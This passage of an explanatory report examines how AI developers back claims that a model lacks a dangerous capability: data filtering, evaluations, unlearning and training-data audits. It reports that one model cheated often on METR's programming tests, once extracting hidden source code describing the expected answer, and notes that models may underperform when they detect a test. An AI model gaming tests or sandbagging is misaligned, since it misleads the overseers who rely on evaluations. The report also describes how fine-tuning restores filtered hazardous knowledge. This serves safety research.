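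The filtered models did worse than the circuit-breaking ones under only one kind of tampering, in which O'Brien and colleagues directly altered the models' internal activity. This raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but not their cloze scores. The researchers suspect that the attack brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

A second experiment also suggests that scores can rise without relevant knowledge. The researchers had another model rewrite the 24,453 documents with false information, then trained the filtered models on the result, hoping to make their ignorance last longer. It didn't help, and the models' scores often rose. The false documents could hardly have taught them correct facts. O'Brien and colleagues think it more likely that the biology-themed text made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the tests.

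The paper also lists several limits. The models were weaker than other open models of similar size, had not been trained as chatbots, and were tested only with multiple-choice questions about a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A better attack might have recovered more of the filtered knowledge. Filtering also did not stop the models from using a passage supplied in the prompt.

### Anthropic's experiment

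Anthropic ran a similar experiment on its own models, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that filtering lowered a medium-sized model's score on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. They describe this as a 33 per cent reduction relative to guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33 per cent

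Two-thirds of the score above guessing remained. Each score has a margin of ±0.4. If that is a standard error and the two scores are independent, the true reduction could be from about 22 to 44 per cent.

The filtered model may have gained some of its remaining 5.8 points from shortcuts such as answer length. If so, filtering removed more than a third of its real knowledge. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so there wasn't much knowledge to remove. The result shows that the filter had an effect without a noticeable loss in general knowledge, prose or code, but it would not support a label saying that the model is free of weapons knowledge.

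Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's test score can be a poor guide to how well it filters training data. Of the several classifiers they compared on artificial documents, a large model with written instructions did best, with an F1 of 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model got 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they tried it as a second step after the small one. Adding this step slightly raised the trained model's weapons score instead of lowering it. Chen and colleagues think the artificial documents may have differed too much from real training data. They used the small classifier alone. They left for future work whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

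Commercial developers have made the same kind of claim in less detail. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight model describes filtering harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told the magazine that the large companies could certainly run similar experiments, but were too secretive for anyone to know whether they did.

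### Biological models without viruses

Some models predict sequences of DNA or protein instead of words. They help design medicines but could also help someone design a dangerous virus, and developers usually release the weights. The usual safeguard is to filter the training data. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, trained it on about 9 trillion base pairs, the units of DNA, but left out viruses that can infect human cells. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that this made the model worse at predictions about human viruses. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, also excluded a large set of viral data.

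Later tests found that Evo 2's data exclusion was only partly effective. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black and colleagues trained the model further on viral data, which restored some of the missing ability, including on viruses not in the new data. On one practical task, however, the model did only slightly better than chance.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that further training on some viruses carried over quickly to their close relatives, but much less well to distant ones. They also fitted a simple statistical predictor to Evo 2's internal activity, without changing the model's weights. The predictor judged some properties of viruses about as well as a model whose developers had not filtered out viruses, which a test of Evo 2's ordinary output would not have shown.

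That finding calls for some caution because the predictor learned from labelled examples, so part of its success came from them and not from Evo 2. The unfiltered model in the comparison was also of a different kind, trained on proteins, and nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compares matching pairs of protein models trained with and without viral data. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion weights. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and had almost no effect on their performance on other proteins. The gap on viral proteins widened with model size, mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster.

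Larger filtered models still predicted the effects of mutations on viral proteins better than smaller ones did. Their improvement from the smallest size to the largest was 36 per cent of the unfiltered models' improvement, though the uncertainty is wide (13 to 60 per cent). On other proteins, the filtered models improved 99 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones. This suggests that models learn something about viruses from proteins in general, and that larger models learn more.

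In models with 650 million weights, the broadest filter removed about 42 times as many training entries as the narrowest (4.8 per cent against 0.11 per cent), but did only 1.6 times as much damage to performance on viral proteins. A narrow filter mostly affected the virus families it removed, so a model trained without data on human viruses may perform just as well on other viruses.

Maiwald and colleagues were able to undo the filtering by training the models on the missing data. This cost less than $80 in computing, even for the largest model. They did not count the cost of finding the data, because most of it is public. They did each training run only once. They also stress that their tests measure predictions about viruses, not the ability to cause harm.

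### Combining what remains

A capability can arise from permitted data, as it did when the protein models were scaled up. Maiwald and colleagues found another example when they further trained a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. This closed between a third and nearly two-thirds of its original gap to the unfiltered model on viral proteins, depending on the test. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model for ordinary work could therefore restore part of what the filter removed without using the excluded data.

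Image generators can combine concepts they learned separately. A model trained on both images of children and adult sexual content may be able to produce child sexual abuse imagery even if its training set contained none. Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and the non-profit All Tech Is Human therefore recommend removing images of children from datasets that include adult sexual content. Many companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, have pledged to follow their recommendations.

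In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested how well filtering images of children out of training data works. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a picture of a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in and counted how many attempts a user needed to get one. They tried more than 20 automatic methods of finding images of children in a dataset. The best found 94 per cent of them, which would leave millions in a dataset of billions of images.

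Models trained on the filtered data needed only a few more attempts than unfiltered ones to produce the stand-in. Further training reduced that difference and could bring the concept back even after perfect filtering. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters offer limited protection when a company keeps the weights private and none when anyone can download them. The exact figures might differ for real abuse imagery, which combines different concepts. But regardless of the stand-in, the detectors are weak and someone with the weights can train the model further.

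Filtering also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. They had trouble drawing playgrounds, and requests for "woman" or "mother" gave different results than before. An earlier team had removed all images of people from a training set and then could not get the model to draw a person. That is much stronger evidence that a capability is absent, at least for users who can only write prompts, but few customers want an image generator that can't draw people.

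### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that such text can pass on a trait even when a filter for unwanted content finds nothing wrong with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, and then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining replies. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats.

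Filtering this training set with a word list for cats would remove nothing, and a person reading the set would find nothing to remove either. The claim that the data is free of cats would be true under any cut-off, including zero.

Nief and colleagues found the effect in more cases than Cloud and colleagues had, but also found it fragile. Both teams fine-tuned open-weight models with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In Nief and colleagues' tests, the effect was strongest for add-ons of moderate size and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

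Whether the trait appeared also depended on the student's standing instructions. Nief and colleagues told a student in its instructions that it was ChatGPT, and fine-tuned it on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. The student had mentioned wolves in about 9 per cent of its replies before fine-tuning. Afterwards, it mentioned them in 98 per cent of replies when tested with the same instruction, but in 1 per cent with its maker's usual instruction. A tester who used only the usual instruction would have declared the student free of the trait.

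The title of Nief and colleagues' paper is slightly stronger than their evidence supports. Cloud and colleagues also reliably found the effect in OpenAI models fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service. OpenAI does not publish how that service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether their explanation applies to those models.

The trait in these experiments was a preference, which matters more for most "free of" claims. The steps of a chemical synthesis take far more information to specify than a liking for wolves, and neither team showed that a model can pass on technical knowledge through lists of numbers. Subliminal learning is a reason to doubt that clean data guarantees harmless behaviour, but so far only a weak reason to doubt that filtering removes knowledge.

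### Knowledge and behaviour

Other experiments suggest that filtering works better on knowledge than on behaviour. Two teams, led by Maini and by Li, trained models on data from which they had removed toxic or otherwise harmful text, then trained the models to behave safely. Some attacks worked better on these models than on models given the same safety training after learning from unfiltered data. Both teams suggested that a model may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it.

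O'Brien and colleagues ran further tests on Maini's models and found that the filtered ones were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. To reconcile this with their own results, they suggest that scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of the documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. Insulting someone or trying to comply with a harmful request takes no precise knowledge, and a model can learn to do it from all kinds of text. This hypothesis comes from comparing studies with different models and methods. If it is right, a developer who removes racist text from a training set has little basis for claiming that the chatbot won't write any.

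### How durable is the ignorance?

Filtering the training data is arguably a better basis for a label than the alternatives. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) argues for acting on the training data because developers struggle to remove what a model has already learned. Fine-tuning can bring out knowledge that a refusal or a scrambled network only hides, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had to learn the subject from new text. Filtering also helps a company that keeps its weights private, since a user who gets past the refusals can't extract knowledge the model never had.

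In absolute terms, the protection is cheap to remove. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a large amount and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. Maiwald and colleagues put the computing cost of one such attack at about $50. O'Brien and colleagues present 10,000 steps as the length of attack the models resisted, while Maiwald and colleagues treat it as the upper end of what an attacker needs to recover the lost performance.

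Both teams agree that the attacker also needs suitable data. The WMDP documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that truly dangerous material would be even harder to assemble. The data missing from the protein models, however, is in public databases, so a buyer can learn almost nothing from the label "trained without viral data" about what a determined user could do with the weights. The same kind of label would be much more informative for a language model trained without laboratory know-how that few people have written down.

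Filtering also protects best against misuse of knowledge that is hard to look up. For an assistant that can search the web, as one version of Alembic can, filtering mainly ensures that the model cannot answer from memory. That assurance is useful for a model that people run offline or that a company offers without search.

It is also unclear whether these results apply to the largest commercial models. The language models in the 2026 follow-ups were smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*. The largest, in a study by Roland and colleagues, had 5 billion weights. That study found that filtering removes more capability from larger models, as Rathi and Radford had found before it. Maiwald and colleagues found the same for protein models.

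Researchers agree less on whether larger models are also harder to restore. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more text to recover their ability to predict viral sequences, even as a share of their original training text. Rathi and Radford had found that this share fell as language models grew. If the protein result holds at much larger sizes, the cost of an attack could become a real obstacle, but nobody has shown this yet.

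Glarou and Jaggi tried to make a model's lack of medical knowledge last longer by suppressing that knowledge during training as well as filtering the data. Between ordinary training steps on the filtered text, they used gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make a model worse at predicting the text it is given. With 1 billion weights, the resulting model needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning on medical papers to match an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone. A developer who used this method could make a stronger claim about what the model can't do, but could no longer say that it had trained without the data, because the method runs unwanted text through the model during training.

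## Can a capability be shown to be absent or below a threshold?

Most commercial language models are trained on a large part of the public web, so their developers can rarely argue that a model lacks a capability because the relevant data was missing from its training. Instead, they use tests to make what researchers call an inability argument. The developer defines the dangerous capability, then picks easier tasks that any model with the capability should manage. Testers try hard to get the model to do those tasks. If the model falls well short, the developer concludes that it has not reached the threshold.

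Suppose Alembic's maker wants to claim that Alembic can't plan the synthesis of a nerve agent. Chemists choose 50 harmless compounds they consider easier to make, and Alembic fails to plan a usable synthesis for any of them. The claim follows if every model that can plan the nerve agent's synthesis can also plan these. The easier tasks also give some early warning, since a later version of Alembic should pass them before it can plan the nerve agent's synthesis. But the chemists judged how hard the tasks are for chemists, and a model trained on many papers about the nerve agent and none about the 50 compounds could fail the test and still have the capability.

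The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body, describes several versions of this argument. A developer can show that a new model scores below an older one it already considers safe. It can show that the model lacks a skill experts regard as a bottleneck, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. The most expensive option is to simulate a large part of an attack with harmless materials and measure how much the model helps.

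### Defining the capability

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for one of the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to design and deploy a new one.

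Neither definition contains a number, and other companies' policies are no more exact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. The scores cover only written policies, so a company may be more exact in practice.

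A vague threshold can also change. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of policy changes, the CB-2 definition used to focus on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification. But helping a team that already has experts sounds easier than replacing a world-leading specialist, so a model could plausibly have met the old definition but not the new one.

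### Stand-in tasks

Nobody can test CB-2 directly, because that would mean developing a weapon. Anthropic used indirect tests for its Mythos 5.1 model, including virology questions, an RNA design task that 57 human specialists had also attempted, and a planning exercise about a crop disease.

In the planning exercise, five teams had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered fungus. Each team paired a specialist in using language models with a biologist, who was a plant disease expert on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. The expert teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. The company that ran the exercise concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agrees.

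That is some evidence that Mythos 5.1 can substitute for scarce expertise, which is the capability CB-2 covers. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below CB-2, mostly because of how it performed when experts tried to plan attacks with it. They scored its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert, and nobody gave it a 4. The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third chemist gave it 0. The testers also found that the model rarely produced new ideas, overstated what its designs could do, and made errors of scale that only an expert would catch.

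The attack-planning exercise tests something closer to the threshold than a crop-disease exercise does, so it deserves more weight. But it relies on a few people's ratings, and the chemists' scores suggest that the result depends heavily on who is using the model. Testers may also choose the wrong bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model that fails at devising new threats may still help in ways nobody tested, and that an attacker can use a second model to make up for the first one's weaknesses.

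### Elicitation

A low score is good evidence that a model lacks a capability only if testers tried at least as hard to elicit it as a realistic attacker would. One standard method is to test a version of the model that has had little or no training to refuse. Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1 to test attack planning, because refusals would have lowered the scores. This version still occasionally refused or did poorly on harmful tasks, but Anthropic believes this made no significant difference to its conclusions.

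A more serious problem is that the helpful-only version may have been worse than the final model at judging its own accuracy. Anthropic acknowledges this, and adds that the final model had some of the same faults. Poor calibration was one of the weaknesses that led Anthropic to conclude that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2. A tester can therefore remove the refusals and still underestimate the capability, because the altered model differs in other ways too. Testers could measure the difference by running both versions on a sample of the same tasks that the final model doesn't refuse.

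Models may also underperform when they detect a test, and a low score doesn't reveal whether that happened.

Elicitation also improves after release, as users find better prompts and build new tools. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests leaving a margin for this improvement or treating a result as valid only for a limited time.

### Arguing from an earlier model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model in September, treats CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached. It treats CB-2 as not reached because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below that threshold.

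Comparing a new model with its predecessor saves work and is reasonable over one step, but small differences add up over several. Suppose a threshold is set at 100 points and a company has thoroughly tested a model that scored 80. If each of the next three models scores 8 per cent higher than the last, the third scores about 101 and crosses the threshold. The company can avoid this by comparing every new model with the one it tested thoroughly, and by deciding in advance how large an improvement will trigger new tests.

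An overall comparison can also hide an improvement in the field that matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, argues that it is "not more capable overall" than Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi agrees but notes that Opus 5 looks slightly better than Mythos 5 on virology. He also complains that models already score near the maximum on Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the verdict rests on judgement.

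Comparisons between models are less sensitive to a biased grader than absolute cut-offs are. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological misuse, scoring how well each model resisted a persistent attacker and how usable its harmful answers were when it complied. Three experts checked a sample of the automatic grader's scores. The grader ranked the replies in broadly the same order as the experts did, but on a 100-point scale it scored resistance about 24 points too high and harm about 18 points too high. With a harm cut-off of 50, an answer the experts scored at 40 would fail. The resistance error is more worrying because it makes models look safer than they are. *FUSE* therefore uses the grader to rank models and not to measure absolute risk.

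### When the scoring rule decides

METR (2026) could not settle on a score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated so often. METR's usual measure is the 50 per cent time horizon. Its testers give a model more than 100 programming tasks, estimate how long each would take a skilled person, and work out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

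METR gives three results, depending on how it scores those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the standard rule puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. Counting the cheating as success puts Sol far ahead. If a company had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 50 hours, Sol would exceed that cut-off under the other two rules but fall below it under the standard one.

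None of the rules is right for every purpose. If a model cheats because it can't do a task honestly, failure is the correct score. If it could have done the task but found a quicker way, the standard rule of scoring cheating as failure understates what it can do. For a claim that a model can't do long programming tasks, the cautious choice is the rule that gives the highest score. For a claim that a model can't break into computer systems, some of the cheating is itself evidence against the claim.

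METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement, but it still judged that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far beyond existing models. That was probably the best judgement available, but this reasoning would be least reliable when a threshold matters most, which is when a model breaks the trend.

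### "Cannot rule out"

An estimate with an interval can lead to one of three verdicts. If the whole interval is below the threshold, the developer can say that the model is below it. If the whole interval is above, the model has reached it. If the threshold falls inside the interval, the developer can't rule out that the model has reached it. Most safety tests don't produce a clear interval, but the same logic applies to a judgement based on mixed evidence.

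OpenAI's August verdict on Astra was of the last kind, and 25 days later the company declared that the Critical level for cyberattacks had been reached. A company that treated "not shown to be dangerous" as "safe" would have kept working without the stricter rules during those weeks.

It is easier to show that a model can carry out cyberattacks than that it can help make biological weapons. Testers can let a model attack a copy of real software, and one success on a hard enough target shows that it has the capability. For biological weapons, Anthropic has no comparable way to settle whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold. Anthropic writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 passes it, and so treats the model as if it does.

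That is the right policy for choosing safeguards, but outsiders learn little about the model from it. A company can say it "cannot rule out" a capability when the model almost certainly has it, and also when nobody has tested for it properly. Once the safeguards are in place, the company has less reason to find out which is true. Anthropic says that in such cases it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold.

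Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how hard it can be to reach any verdict. The Anthropic card for Opus 5.5 reports that the company's internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its progress, and that outside testing was consistent with this. METR (2026) did the outside testing with five tasks and ten working days of access to the model, and stated that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

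Six weeks later, METR published the results of a much longer investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, since October 2025, the company's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. Taking 80 per cent of the increase gives a rough figure for the speed-up due to AI:

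1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

The same calculation gives 1.4 for the bottom of the interval and 2.4 for the top. The threshold of 2 is inside that range, so these figures do not show whether Anthropic was above or below it. Infobae also reports METR's caution that the index could exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

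People at METR and Anthropic differed on how much the findings showed. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already, in a comment that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it hard to say by how much. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stands in relation to its own policy, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces.

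The September card may still have been accurate, because METR's investigation ran until the end of October and included newer models that Anthropic had not released. But "our measures do not show a 2× acceleration" is a weaker statement than "our measures show an acceleration of less than 2×", and readers can easily confuse the two.

### No significant difference

The same confusion arises in trials that compare people with and without an AI model. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

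Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a large effect. A standard calculation gives a 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two success rates of about 0.2 to 2.8, so the result is compatible with AI making success anywhere from a fifth as likely to nearly three times as likely. The trial would have needed over 600 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent.

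More people completed individual tasks, so the researchers had more data on these. Using a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Because the interval includes 1, the result doesn't show that AI helped. But if the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, there is about an 85 per cent chance that AI helped and a 13 per cent chance that it at least doubled the likelihood of success. Reporting only "no significant difference" would therefore mislead most readers.

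To show that the help is small, a tester needs equivalence testing. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that there is no difference and looks for evidence against it. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the difference is large enough to matter, and the tester has to find evidence against that. Before the trial, the tester sets a margin, which is the largest difference that would be acceptable. The full version checks both directions, but a claim about danger only needs the upper one:

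conclude "below the margin" only if the upper confidence bound is below the margin

The upper end of the interval in this trial is 2.62. (Equivalence tests often use a 90 per cent interval, which would end at about 2.4.) The trial therefore supports the claim that these AI models made success on a typical task less than three times as likely. It does not support the same claim with a margin of 2 or 1.5. Whether a threefold increase is acceptable depends on how many people would try to make a weapon and how often they would succeed without help, so a statistician can't choose the margin alone. The tester also has to choose the margin before seeing the data, because a company that chose it afterwards could always pass by setting it above the result, for example at 3 in this trial.

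Narrow margins require large trials. If AI gave no help, a trial would need roughly four times as many people, about 600, for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the increase was below 1.5 times. If the true increase were 1.4 times, it would need about 20,000. These rough figures assume that uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of participants.

The result also applies only to the models in the trial, which were more than a year old by late 2026. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such studies may be too expensive to repeat for every model and suggests running them periodically. Between studies, a developer would again have to argue by comparison.

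### Unlearning as a claim of removal

A developer can try to remove a capability from a finished model, instead of showing that the model never had it. Most methods for doing this, called unlearning, use two sets of text, one with the knowledge to remove and one with the knowledge to keep. Some methods use gradient ascent on the unwanted text, some scramble the network's processing of it, and others train the model to give wrong answers. The developer then shows that the model fails questions it used to answer correctly.

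A model's failure to answer questions doesn't prove that it has lost the knowledge. Retraining it on the missing facts can't settle the matter either, because if the answers come back, the retraining may have taught them afresh. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) avoids this problem by dividing the removed facts into two unrelated groups, retraining the model on one and testing it on the other. A model that had lost the facts would gain little on the second group. The retrained models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy on it, so the unlearning methods had mostly made the knowledge harder to reach.

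*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) suggests that poor methods are not the only problem. Lee and colleagues trained a model to imitate another model that had never seen the unwanted material. The two models behaved alike, which is close to an ideal outcome for unlearning, but a little fine-tuning brought the capability back. A developer who measured Yoon and colleagues' distance from a clean baseline only by comparing replies would have passed this model.

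Lee and colleagues got better results by training a fresh or partly randomised network on the unlearned model's output, so that it copied the behaviour without the hidden capability. On simple language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest version was as hard to reverse as retraining on perfectly filtered data, and took 60 to 80 per cent as much computing. This removes the capability, or comes close to doing so, but for a large commercial model it would take nearly as much computing as starting again. Later comparisons, including Rathi and Radford's, also support leaving the knowledge out from the start.

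Unlearning can still be worth doing when a company keeps the weights private and doesn't let customers fine-tune the model. Customers then can't retrain the model to bring the knowledge back, though some may find prompts that do. The company could fairly say that it had suppressed the knowledge. Before saying that it had removed the knowledge, the company should compare how quickly the unlearned model and a model that never had the knowledge learn it during fine-tuning.

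### What a margin can support

Despite these difficulties, a claim with stated limits is still possible. For example, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. If experts thought a model would need a horizon of at least 40 hours to be dangerous in some respect, the top of METR's range would be about one-seventh of that threshold. The estimate could be badly wrong, and users could find much better ways to prompt the model, and it would still be below the threshold.

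A margin has to cover the uncertainty in the measurement and any improvement in elicitation while the claim is in use. If the threshold is a guess, the margin has to cover that too. AI developers have no agreed counterpart to the tenfold margin in the FDA's safety assessment for gluten. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities by scientists from 11 countries, calls for better measurement methods, partly to reduce the need for large margins.

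Positive controls make a margin more believable. Alembic's maker could give its 50 harmless syntheses to a model known to be good at chemistry. If that model fails as well, Alembic's failure isn't evidence that it lacks the capability. To check the elicitation, the company could train a capable model to refuse and see whether its testers can get the skill back. A laboratory trial could include a third group with an experienced tutor. If even the tutor made no measurable difference, the trial would be too weak to support any conclusion about AI.

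Together, these checks can support a statement such as "with web search and two weeks of expert prompting, this model was at less than a quarter of the threshold in June". Such a statement is easiest to establish for models well behind the leaders. When METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts, the top of the interval was 160 times the estimate, which is too wide for any developer to set a useful margin.

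## Can an outsider check that a model was not trained on certain data?

An outsider who has only the finished model can sometimes prove that its developer trained it on a given text, but can't prove that the developer left the text out. Proving exclusion requires records of the training run, and even good records help only if the outsider knows which text to look for.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. Most methods start from the model's loss on the item, which is low if the model predicts the text well. The simplest method sets one cut-off for all items and treats anything with a lower loss as training data. Newer methods estimate how likely that loss would be if the model had trained on the item and if it hadn't. This corrects for texts that any model predicts well, such as a standard software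 licence.

A result of "not a member" is weak evidence that a text was absent from the training data, because a model trained on a document once among billions may predict it hardly better than before. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which current methods were largely ineffective once researchers had removed giveaways such as date differences between members and non-members. A test that rarely detects members will return "not a member" for most texts, whether or not the developer trained on them.

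Zhang and colleagues argue that a positive result doesn't prove inclusion either. A judge would need to know the false positive rate, or how often a model not trained on the text would give the same result. To measure it, someone would have to train many copies of the model without the text. Outsiders don't have the training data or method, and couldn't afford the computing if they did.

They therefore use substitutes, such as testing the model on articles published after its training ended, which it cannot have seen. But articles from 2023 mention events of 2023, so the model may give them a higher loss than older articles for that reason alone. Even without such differences, the check measures the false positive rate for other articles, not for the article in question. Suppose half of all models trained without a certain article would give it a low loss by chance, while every model gives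 every other unseen article a high loss. A test that treats low loss as a sign of training would have a false positive rate of 50 per cent for that article, but a check on the other articles would put the rate at zero.

Choosing articles from just before and just after the model's cut-off date removes most of the difference in subject. But this method works only for texts from those few weeks, and the developer may have collected the articles' website a year earlier.

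An author could also test whether a model predicts a published text better than drafts that nobody else has seen. Zhang and colleagues object with a hypothetical case in which J.K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random from a list, so that "Leo Osborne" is as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer then removes every excerpt from the books and trains only on material such as Wikipedia. The model will still predict the Harry Potter version better than the Leo Osborne version, because the web is full of pages about Harry Potter. The test would wrongly indicate that the developer trained on the books. Even a true claim that the books were excluded might mean little to the author, since the model can still learn the story from other sources.

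### Three sound tests, and whether they can show exclusion

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model trained on a text. The first is a canary, a random string that the owner hides in the text before publishing it. A news site might add a random nine-digit number to each article. The owner later ranks the real number against the numbers that could have been drawn instead, by how well the model predicts each. If the model never saw the article, the real number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so

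false positive rate ≤ k ÷ number of possible strings

where k is the lowest rank that the owner counts as a hit. Counting only the top 1 per cent gives a false positive rate of at most 1 per cent, and nobody has to train another model.

A watermark spreads a similar random signal through the wording. The owner uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens (words or parts of words) and writes with slightly more green ones. A model that trains on the text tends to favour green tokens too. In one example, a passage had 28 green tokens when about 9 were expected. The probability of this happening by chance is about 7 in 100 trillion.

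The last kind is extraction, in which the model reproduces a long passage when given a short prompt. The passage needs to be unpredictable and at least about 50 tokens long, so that the model is very unlikely to produce it by chance or copy it from the prompt.

All three tests keep false positives rare. But a claim that data was excluded depends on the false negative rate, the chance that a test misses a text the developer did use. To measure that rate, a tester needs models known to have trained on the text. Outsiders can't produce versions of a large commercial model, either with the text or without it.

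Canaries come closest to working in reverse. Suppose a publisher hides a different random string in each of 1,000 articles and counts how many rank in the top 1 per cent. If the model saw none of the articles, about 10 will. Suppose also that a positive control, a similar model known to have trained on such articles, ranks 21 per cent of its strings that high. Then

expected hits = 10 + 200 × share of the articles used

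If the publisher counts 10 hits, the highest expected number still compatible with that count at 95 per cent confidence is about 17. The upper confidence bound on the share is therefore 3.5 per cent, or 35 articles. That would be a useful result, but it requires a basis for the 21 per cent figure. The developer could plant its own strings as a control, but it could also repeat them until they were easy to find. The developer could also strip hidden strings from web pages and train on the visible article, and the test would then find nothing.

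The other two methods, watermarking and extraction, are worse at showing that data was excluded. According to Zhang and colleagues, a watermark is detectable when as little as 5 per cent of the training text carries it. In a training set of one trillion tokens, that is 50 billion tokens, far more than most publishers own. A failed extraction is even weaker evidence, because a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it, and an output filter can block text that the model could reproduce.

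### Forged training records

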